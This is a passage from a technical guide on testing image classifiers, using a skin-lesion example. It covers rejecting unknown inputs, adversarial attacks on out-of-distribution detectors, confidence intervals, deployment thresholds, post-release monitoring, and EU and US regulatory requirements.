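Every network had a serious weakness on at least one of the five types of image. Networks without adversarial training did worst on adversarial images, while most adversarially trained networks did worst on unrecognisable images. One CIFAR-100 network accepted about 94% of the unrecognisable images. Three of the 16 RobustBench networks did worst on novel classes. The highest average over the five types was 77.4%.

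AUROC can overstate how well a network rejects images of unknown classes. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96 on the three sets of novel classes, but at a realistic threshold it accepted a quarter of those images.

Adversarial training may make unknown classes harder to reject because it narrows the gaps between class scores. The network is then less confident on ordinary images, so the threshold has to be low enough to accept them. Spratling concludes that much of the work on adversarial training may have been wasted, since an attacker can fool these networks with random images. But random images only help attackers who don't need to preserve the original content. They might help a thief unlock a stolen phone, but not someone distributing a pirated film, which has to stay watchable.

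The results in the adversarial column are also probably too favourable. AutoAttack is designed only to change the predicted class, so it often leaves the network with low confidence, and rejecting the image then counts as a success. An attacker who knows about the threshold would look for a high-confidence error.

### Choosing the unknown images

The score on novel classes depends on which classes the tester picks. Zhang and colleagues separate "near" sets, which resemble the training images, from "far" sets, which are usually easier to reject. For CIFAR-10, other everyday objects are near, and digits and textures are far. For the skin-lesion classifier, insect bites and scars would be near, and a desk or a blank frame would be far. A classifier that reliably rejects desks may still fail to reject insect bites, so near and far sets need separate scores.

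Unknown-class test sets often contain known classes by mistake. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, found that ImageNet-O, a popular set of supposedly unknown objects, includes "pastry dough" although "dough" is an ImageNet class. A classifier that correctly answers "dough" then loses a point. Spratling's novel images for ImageNet include this set, so such errors may explain part of the low score there. Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours selecting 637 classes that people can tell apart from ImageNet's, and another six checking individual images. They had to watch for pairs such as "aqualung" and "scuba diver", because nearly every photograph of an aqualung also shows a scuba diver.

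If the developer tunes the rejection method on images of unknown classes, the final test should use different unknown classes. Otherwise, the method may do well only because it has learned to recognise those particular objects.

### Does a more accurate classifier reject better?

Several earlier studies found that classifiers with higher held-out accuracy were also better at telling images of known classes from images of unknown ones. Most of these studies compared networks of different designs, so the differences in design could have caused both improvements. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the design fixed in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They tested each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, trained on ImageNet by different methods, with 21 rejection methods on eight sets of images of unknown classes.

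Average AUROC rose with held-out accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it. The networks below 76% were mostly adversarially trained, so the rise may come from that training rather than from accuracy. The decline is too weak for held-out accuracy above 76% to be a useful guide to rejection. The researchers link the decline to training methods such as MixUp, which blends pairs of images and can make the scores of known and unknown images overlap more.

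The choice of rejection method mattered too, and the best choice depended on the network. Krumpl and colleagues compared maximum softmax probability with GRAM, which uses statistics of the network's internal features:

| Task (AUROC) | Maximum softmax probability | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified known images vs. unknown | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Misclassified known images vs. unknown | 0.68 | 0.90 |
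| Correctly classified vs. misclassified known images | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Maximum softmax probability often fails to distinguish the classifier's errors on known classes from images of unknown objects. This does no harm if both go to the same doctor, and catching errors is a benefit. GRAM is better for collecting examples of new classes, but it catches errors no better than chance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, also found that simple probability scores were best at catching errors. The best methods for detecting unknown images depended on the network's design and on how different the images were from the known ones. As with the stress tests, the tester should therefore use the exact network that the company will release.

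### Attacks on rejection methods

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether 16 rejection methods could protect against adversarial examples by rejecting the altered images, and judged all of them inadequate. The next table gives the AUROC for distinguishing attacked images from ordinary ones, for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The PGD and FGSM attacks had a perturbation budget of 4/255. DeepFool searches for the smallest alteration that changes the classifier's answer.

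| Rejection method | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

An AUROC of 0.04 is far worse than guessing. It occurs because PGD keeps raising the loss after the answer has changed, which leaves the network more confident in the wrong class than it usually is in the right one. The two Mahalanobis methods measure how far an image's internal features are from the average for each class, allowing for how the features vary together. They detect PGD very well but do much worse against DeepFool, which barely crosses the boundary between classes, so a tester who tried only PGD would have overestimated them. The published figures for a Swin transformer are identical to those for a smaller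 network on 200 ImageNet classes, which looks like a copying error, so the ResNet-50 results are safer to use.

Those attacks targeted only the classifier, whereas Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, attacked the rejection score itself. An attacker can raise the score of an unknown image so that the classifier accepts it, or lower the score of a known image so that the classifier rejects it. On CIFAR-10, raising the scores with a perturbation budget of 8/255 cut the AUROC of maximum softmax probability to 0.04.

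Their defence, ROSS, borrows from randomized smoothing. It adds random noise to 25 copies of the image, computes a rejection score for each, and takes the median. It then raises the result for images whose median is already high and whose scores vary little between copies. The amount of noise sets a tradeoff, shown here for ROSS with a rejection score called GEN:

| Noise (standard deviation, 0–1 scale) | AUROC without attack | AUROC under attack (8/255, raised scores) |
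|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

ROSS prevents the complete collapse, but an AUROC of 0.54 is barely better than guessing. With a budget of 2/255 and noise of 0.1, the AUROC under attack was a more useful 0.79. The main experiments attacked the underlying score rather than ROSS as a whole. Stoica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on the full method. It was weaker than the ordinary attack, but they report it for only one budget and with five noisy copies instead of 25. ROSS adds little computing time when the copies are processed together, raising the time per image from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

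### When rejection removes shifted images of known classes

A stricter threshold rejects more unknown objects but also more known objects in unfamiliar conditions. Many rejection methods respond to an image's unfamiliar look as well as its content. Yang and colleagues compared drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes with photographs of new classes, matching the two groups by their distance from ordinary ImageNet images. The newer rejection methods flagged the renditions more readily than the new classes, and they were more prone to this than maximum softmax probability was. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich lowered its rank by almost 40% under two of these methods, although the network still classified it the same way.

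Spratling's results for the PixMix network show the conflict. When the network accepted 99% of correctly classified clean images instead of 95%, its DAR on corrupted images rose from 85.4% to 89.0%, but its DAR on novel classes fell from 88.0% to 73.3%. The same change lowered both scores for the ordinary network. That network misclassifies about a quarter of corrupted images, compared with 12% for PixMix, so rejecting a corrupted image is more often the right decision for it.

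The cost of a strict threshold depends on how common each kind of image is. Suppose the skin-lesion company compares two thresholds on 10,000 images:

| Images | Number | Rejected, lenient threshold | Rejected, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions, dermatoscope | 8,400 | 420 | 840 |
| Lesions, phone | 1,500 | 300 | 600 |
| Unknown objects | 100 | 50 | 70 |

The strict threshold catches 20 more unknown objects and rejects 720 more photographs of lesions. If the classifier would have labelled most of those 720 correctly, this is a poor exchange. If it would have mislabelled most of the extra phone photographs, the strict threshold may be worth using for phones alone.

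Researchers disagree about whether a classifier should ever reject a shifted image of a known class. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) counts such rejections as mistakes, because a classifier ought to cope with new conditions. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some defects in medical images make the classifier's answer unreliable, and that rejection is then the best response. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) recommends that developers choose deliberately between coping with a shift and flagging it.

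The choice can differ between conditions. The company could require the classifier to accept phone photographs taken in ordinary light and reject those where glare hides the edge of the lesion. It would then count rejections in the first group and acceptances in the second as errors. If the classifier rejects too many good phone photographs, the company can use labelled phone images to set a separate threshold for phones. The classifier would then also accept more unknown objects photographed with phones, so the company would have to repeat the unknown-class test on phone images.

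## Reporting the results and deciding whether to deploy

The skin-lesion company now has results for ordinary images, shifted images, attacks and unknown objects. The people deciding whether to release the classifier may read only one page, so that page has to show where the classifier fails as well as how often it is right.

### A one-page report

The page begins by listing the network version, rejection threshold and image-processing software that the company tested, and the dates of the tests. The figures here are invented, with one lesion per patient. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

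| Images | Cancers referred, % of 200 | Harmless lesions not referred, % of 1,000 | Cancers referred at the worst site | Images rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out, two training hospitals | 92 (87–95) | 95 (93–96) | 90 of 100 (83–94%) | 4 |
| Five new clinics, familiar dermatoscope | 90 (85–93) | 95 (93–96) | 33 of 40 (68–91%) | 5 |
| Five new clinics, newer dermatoscope | 88 (83–92) | 94 (92–95) | 32 of 40 (65–90%) | 6 |
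| Five new clinics, phone | 70 (63–76) | 85 (83–87) | 22 of 40 (40–69%) | 20 |

If the classifier did worse on one range of skin tones than at the worst clinic, that range would replace the clinic in the fourth column. The accuracy columns leave out rejected images, so readers need the last column to interpret them. If the classifier rejects cancers as often as other lesions, it refers 56 of every 100 cancers photographed with phones, misses 24 and rejects 20.

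| Test | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated photographs | Ten photographs of each of 300 harmless lesions | 78% never got a "refer" (73–82) |
| Black-box attack | Edited files, l-infinity budget of 4/255, 100 tries on each of 300 harmless lesions | 41% still "no referral" (36–47) |
| White-box attack | AutoAttack, l-infinity budget of 4/255, 1,000 images | 0% still correct (0–0.4) |
| Unknown objects, near | 200 photographs of insect bites and scars | 35% rejected (29–42) |
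| Unknown objects, far | 200 photographs of desks and blank frames | 95% rejected (91–97) |
| Not tested | Stickers or make-up on the skin, tampering with the training data, children, clinics abroad | – |

The last row needs a reason for each omission. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the company passed a test or never ran it.

### Sampling error

For a score p measured on n independent images, the usual 95% margin of error is

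$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

When accuracy is near 50%, as it often is under adversarial attack, the margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 attacked images and about 1 point with 10,000. With 200 local images and a score near 80%, it is about 5.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

This formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. If no image survives an attack, it gives a margin of zero, as if the tester had proved that none ever could. The Wilson interval, used in the tables above, avoids this. With z = 1.96, its limits are

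$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

Both formulas assume independent images, but four photographs of the same patient usually carry less information than four of different patients. If the correlation between correct answers within a patient is ρ and each patient supplies m images, the effective number of images is n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With four images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number for 1,000 images is 400, and the margin of error at an accuracy near 80% grows from 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points.

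To compare two classifiers, the company should test both on the same images and count the images that only one gets right. Suppose that both are right on 760 of 1,000 images, only A is right on 70, and only B is right on 40. A's accuracy is 83% and B's is 80%, and their separate confidence intervals overlap. But the margin of error for the difference depends only on the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong, and the difference is 3 ± 2 points. Overlapping intervals therefore don't show that two classifiers are equally good.

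The worst subgroup's score needs extra caution because the tester picks that subgroup after seeing the results. If ten groups of 200 images all have a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 76% by chance. Searching through thousands of possible groups, as OODSelect does, makes this problem far worse. The company should keep the results for all its predefined groups in an appendix, and it can photograph more patients from the lowest group to find out whether the weakness is real.

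### Attacks and sites outside the interval

A confidence interval shows how much the score could change if the tester repeated the same test on other images from the same source, but not how much it could change under a different attack. One CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested had 89.48% accuracy under one attack and 0% under a stronger one. On 10,000 images, the margin for the first figure would be only 0.6 points, and testing more images would have narrowed the interval without moving it toward 0%. A report should therefore write "at most" before any adversarial accuracy measured only with attacks, however narrow the interval.

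An estimate of accuracy under distribution shift can be too high or too low, and its precision often depends more on the number of sites than on the number of images. Suppose a classifier scores 72, 76, 80, 84 and 88% at five clinics, with 200 images from each. Treating these as 1,000 independent images gives 80 ± 2.5%, but that margin applies only to these five clinics. For the average over all similar clinics, the sample is the five scores, and the margin is about 8 points. For one new clinic the margin is about 19 points, so its accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 99%.

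Even that wide range assumes that the company chose the five clinics at random from those that will use the classifier. An interval calculated from dermatoscope images doesn't apply to phone photos. The company can only test the classifier on phone photos, bar their use or state that its accuracy on them is unknown.

### One combined score or several

A single score gives developers one target, lets a buyer rank many products quickly, and makes it harder for a seller to advertise only the best result. Spratling's benchmark, for example, averages the detection accuracy rate over five types of data, so a classifier can't rank first by doing well on clean images alone.

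Carvalho and colleagues argue for a different kind of single measure, which covers both attacks and shifts but leaves out whether the answers are correct. It needs two versions of the same N images, such as originals and corrupted copies, but no labels. Let p′ᵢ(j) and p″ᵢ(j) be the probabilities that a classifier with K classes gives to class j for the two versions of image i. Their measure, posterior agreement, is

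$$\mathrm{PA}=\max_{\beta\ge 0}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big(K\sum_{j=1}^{K}p'_i(j)\,p''_i(j)\Big),$$

where β sets how sharply differences between class scores turn into probabilities. With two classes, a classifier that always keeps its answer scores up to log 2, or 0.69. If it switches its answer on one image in ten, and all its scores are equally far apart, it gets 0.37. If it switches on half of them, it gets 0.

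Posterior agreement can reveal a loss of confidence before any prediction changes, which accuracy can't do. But it doesn't measure whether the predictions are correct, so it belongs in a report only as an extra line beside accuracy.

Any average of separate scores depends on its weights. CARD-Deck, a compressed network that led a leaderboard for robustness to corruptions, has 83.5% accuracy under shift and 1.0% under attack. A network with standard adversarial training has 64.6% and 49.4%. CARD-Deck has the higher average only if accuracy under attack gets less than 28% of the weight. A published average with equal weights therefore ranks the adversarially trained network higher, even for buyers who face no attackers.

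A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence – Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (2026), also warns that one universal metric would be misleading. Its examples concern different tasks, such as finding objects and generating pictures, so it supports separate robustness scores only by analogy. The stronger reason to report the scores separately is that readers can't recover them from an average, and anyone who wants an average can compute it.

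For distribution shifts, a weighted average of accuracies is the classifier's expected accuracy in use if the weights are the shares of each kind of image it will receive.

### Choosing between two tissue-slide classifiers

The two PathMNIST networks of Mouton and colleagues show how such an average can settle a choice. The ordinary network has a balanced accuracy of 88.55% on held-out slides and 24.89% on corrupted ones, compared with 76.08% and 45.78% for the adversarially trained network. If a share q of the slides at a laboratory is corrupted in the same way as the test images, the two have equal accuracy when

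$$88.55(1-q)+24.89\,q = 76.08(1-q)+45.78\,q .$$

The ordinary network leads by 12.47 points on clean slides, and the other network leads by 20.89 points on corrupted slides. They therefore break even when 12.47/(12.47 + 20.89), or about 37%, of slides are corrupted.

| Share of slides corrupted | Ordinary network (%) | Adversarially trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.6 | 76.1 |
| 20% | 75.8 | 70.0 |
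| 37.4% | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| 50% | 56.7 | 60.9 |

On this evidence, a laboratory that finds defects in 5% of its slides should prefer the ordinary network. The result depends on the kind of defect, though. If the adversarially trained network led by only 10 points on the laboratory's own defective slides, the break-even share would rise to 55%. Balanced accuracy also gives every tissue type equal weight, so a laboratory should repeat the calculation with its own mix of tissues.

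At the break-even point both networks misclassify about a third of the slides, which may well be unacceptable. The laboratory might do better to rescan blurred slides. If a program could reliably separate clean slides from corrupted ones, the laboratory could also send each group to the network that handles it better, which would raise accuracy at the break-even point from 64.8% to 72.6%.

### Why an attacker doesn't fit into the average

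The calculation works because blur does not depend on which network the laboratory buys. But attackers decide whether to attack based on how easily they can fool the network. Suppose fooling the tissue classifier once is worth €100 to somebody, and each attempt costs €60. Under AutoAttack, the ordinary network gets almost every slide wrong, so an attempt earns about €40 on average. The adversarially trained network gets 57.45% right, so an attempt succeeds about 43% of the time and loses about €17 on average. The same person would attack the first network but not the second, so the formula cannot use the same share of attacked slides for both.

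The earlier break-even share for attacks has this weakness too. It shows whether robustness would be worthwhile at a fixed rate of attack, but attacks may soon become more frequent if the classifier is easy to fool.

Average accuracy also doesn't show what an attacker gains. If 1% of slides are attacked, the ordinary network still averages 87.7% and the other network 75.9%, even though nearly every attack on the ordinary network succeeds. This may be tolerable if each successful attack does no more harm than an ordinary error, but not if the classifier controls entry to a building or filters illegal images, because the attacked images are then the ones it is meant to catch.

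Attackers also choose which images to use and how often to try. Against the adversarially trained network, an attacker who needs only one success and has three unrelated slides to try will succeed about 81% of the time. The company should therefore report an attacker's chance of success within the number of tries the system allows, and judge it separately from expected accuracy.

### Minimums and limits on use

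Setting a minimum for each important measure prevents a strong result on one from making up for a dangerous result on another. Suppose the skin-lesion company decided before testing that the classifier must refer at least 85% of cancers with every camera, a level based on how well clinic doctors do without the classifier. The classifier passes with the familiar dermatoscope, where even the lower end of the interval just reaches 85%, but clearly fails with phones. With the newer dermatoscope it refers 88% of cancers, but the interval goes down to 83%. If the true figure is 88%, the company needs to test about 550 cancers instead of 200 to bring the lower end up to 85%.

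Requiring the whole confidence interval to exceed the minimum is sensible when errors do serious harm. For a low-risk use, it may be enough for the score itself to exceed the minimum. The company has to choose the rule before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick the one that lets it deploy the product.

A long list of strict minimums will also reject some good classifiers by chance. A classifier with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only about a 60% chance of passing all ten. The company should set minimums only for the failures that would stop a release and report the other results without a pass mark.

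If the classifier fails a minimum, the company can limit its use instead of cancelling the product. Here it could release the classifier for the familiar dermatoscope, collect more images of cancers from the newer one and block phone photographs. The upload software should enforce the block, because a busy nurse could overlook a warning in the manual. The software could also accept at most two photographs of each lesion. If each photograph of a harmless lesion has a 5% chance of a false "refer", the chance of at least one false "refer" from two photographs is no more than 10%.

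A limit on retakes doesn't stop a clinic from submitting edited files. The black-box attack produced a false "refer" for 59% of harmless lesions, so the company needs either to send images straight from a locked camera to its server, or to accept that a dishonest clinic can obtain false referrals and rely on audits to catch it.

### Monitoring after release

Suppose the company learns the classifier's answers for 50 confirmed cancers each month. If the classifier detects 90% of cancers, it will miss five a month on average. The company could raise an alarm whenever the classifier misses ten or more. If the detection rate hasn't changed, this causes a false alarm in about one month out of 40. If the rate has fallen to 80%, the alarm has a 56% chance of going off in the first month and a 91% chance of going off within three months.

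Doctors soon examine the lesions that the classifier refers, but nobody may look again at the others, so missed cancers are hard to find. If 2% of lesions are cancers, a random check of 100 unreferred lesions will find about 0.2 missed cancers on average, or about 0.4 if the classifier now refers only 80% of cancers. A check this small can't detect the drop. The company would have to arrange follow-up visits for many more patients or match its records against later cancer diagnoses, which could take months.

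Before diagnoses arrive, the company can track the share of images that the classifier rejects, the share it refers and the camera models in use. A sudden change in any of these at a clinic is a reason to label new images from that clinic. Many retakes of one lesion or many uploads from one account can be signs of an attacker. None of these signals measures accuracy, and a shortcut the classifier relies on can stop working without changing them, so the company still needs the slower check against diagnoses.

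### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. Providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of all three throughout the system's life and declare its accuracy, with the metrics used, in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in its environment, and it must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its behaviour. Technical measures must address adversarial examples "where appropriate".

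Article 15 doesn't set a minimum accuracy or perturbation budget, require testing against a particular attack, or expressly require providers to publish adversarial accuracy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns distribution shift. The Act broadly follows this division. Its paragraph on cybersecurity covers attacks, and its paragraph on robustness covers the operating environment. The cybersecurity paragraph refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties". The skin-lesion company's likely attackers are clinic staff who have permission to use the system, so it is unclear whether the phrase covers them.

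These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws in Annex I, including medical devices. A system already on the market by its start date comes under the Act only after a significant change to its design, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws give enough protection to limit some of the Act's requirements, possibly including Article 15. It must publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

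European standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects for them. The first finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. Authorities presume that a company following a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements that standard covers, but a certificate for EN 18286 would not show how well a classifier performs.

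The others were still in preparation when last listed:

| Subject | Stage | Relevance to an image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating computer vision (prEN 18281) | Draft of March 2026 | Defines metrics; test data should represent real operating conditions |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Draft of May 2026 | Covers adversarial examples |
| Accuracy (EN 18229-4) | Project begun in August 2026 | No public draft listed |
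| Robustness (EN 18229-5) | Project begun in August 2026 | No public draft listed |

CEN's draft standard *Artificial Intelligence – Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (2026) gives March 2027 as its publication date. It describes accuracy as a measurement taken at one time under defined conditions, which can't by itself guarantee stable performance at other times or under other conditions. It also requires users to correct for unbalanced classes, for example with balanced accuracy. For robustness, the draft refers readers to Part 2 of another standard, but by July 2026 that part covered transparency, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a summary from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, so anyone using the draft should check its references.

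The cybersecurity standard is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a protective measure is good enough, according to the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). The project began in November 2024 and took about 18 months to produce a public draft. DIN's pages for *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 4: Accuracy* and *Part 5: Robustness* both give a start date of 4 August 2026. At the same pace, their drafts would appear in early 2028, after the Annex III duties begin, though they could come sooner if the committee reuses earlier work. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another delay, because the new dates are fixed and don't depend on the standards being ready.

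International standards give more guidance on how to test robustness than on what scores should count as a pass. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers assessing the robustness of neural networks, and its second part covers formal methods, including proofs like those used in certification. The AI Standards Hub's *Standard for Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition Service* describes an IEEE standard, published in June 2023, with indicators for both interference and adversarial attacks.

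In the United States, the 2025 edition of AI 100-2, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Companies can use its vocabulary to write a threat model, but it sets no required score. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. The draft recommends reporting results for relevant subgroups, discusses monitoring after release, and lists model evasion, the use of adversarial examples, as a security threat. It is not binding, and the acceptable level of performance depends on the device.

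### An order of priority when money is short

A small company may not be able to afford all these tests, mainly because of the labels and expert time they require. Computing is often cheaper than people expect. A 100-step PGD attack on 1,000 images needs 100,000 gradient calculations, about 8% of the number needed for a single pass through ImageNet's training images. Mouton and colleagues found that adversarial training cost about ten times as much as ordinary training, but a company can measure adversarial accuracy without it.

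The cheapest tests that could stop the release should come first. For the skin-lesion company, a reasonable order is:

1. Break down the held-out results by hospital and patient group. The labels already exist, so this may take only an afternoon.
2. Save every image from a few clinics for two weeks and count the rejections. This needs no diagnoses.
3. Label 200 images from the place of use. At a minute per image, two doctors need less than seven hours in total, plus time for disagreements and for tracing biopsy results.
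4. Try the attacker's easiest route, here repeated photographs. If anyone with a motive can edit the files, run AutoAttack on 1,000 images as well.
5. Photograph 200 unknown objects that staff are likely to submit by mistake.
6. Collect more images for any camera or group whose interval still includes its minimum.
7. Pay for adaptive attacks or certification if the release depends on a claim of robustness.

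For a filter that people will try to evade, the fourth step moves to the top.

The company can also stop a test early when the result is clearly bad. If the classifier refers only 25 of the first 50 cancers photographed with phones, the interval runs from 37% to 63%, far below the minimum of 85%, and testing another 150 cancers is very unlikely to raise the result to that minimum. Stopping early to declare a pass is riskier, because checking after every few images makes the company more likely to pass a bad classifier by chance.

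If the company can't afford even the 200 local images, it has no direct evidence of how the classifier performs in its new clinics. It could still run the classifier there without showing its answers to anyone, and compare them with the doctors' diagnoses as those arrive. This delays the product's benefits, but the clinics produce the labels as part of their normal work.
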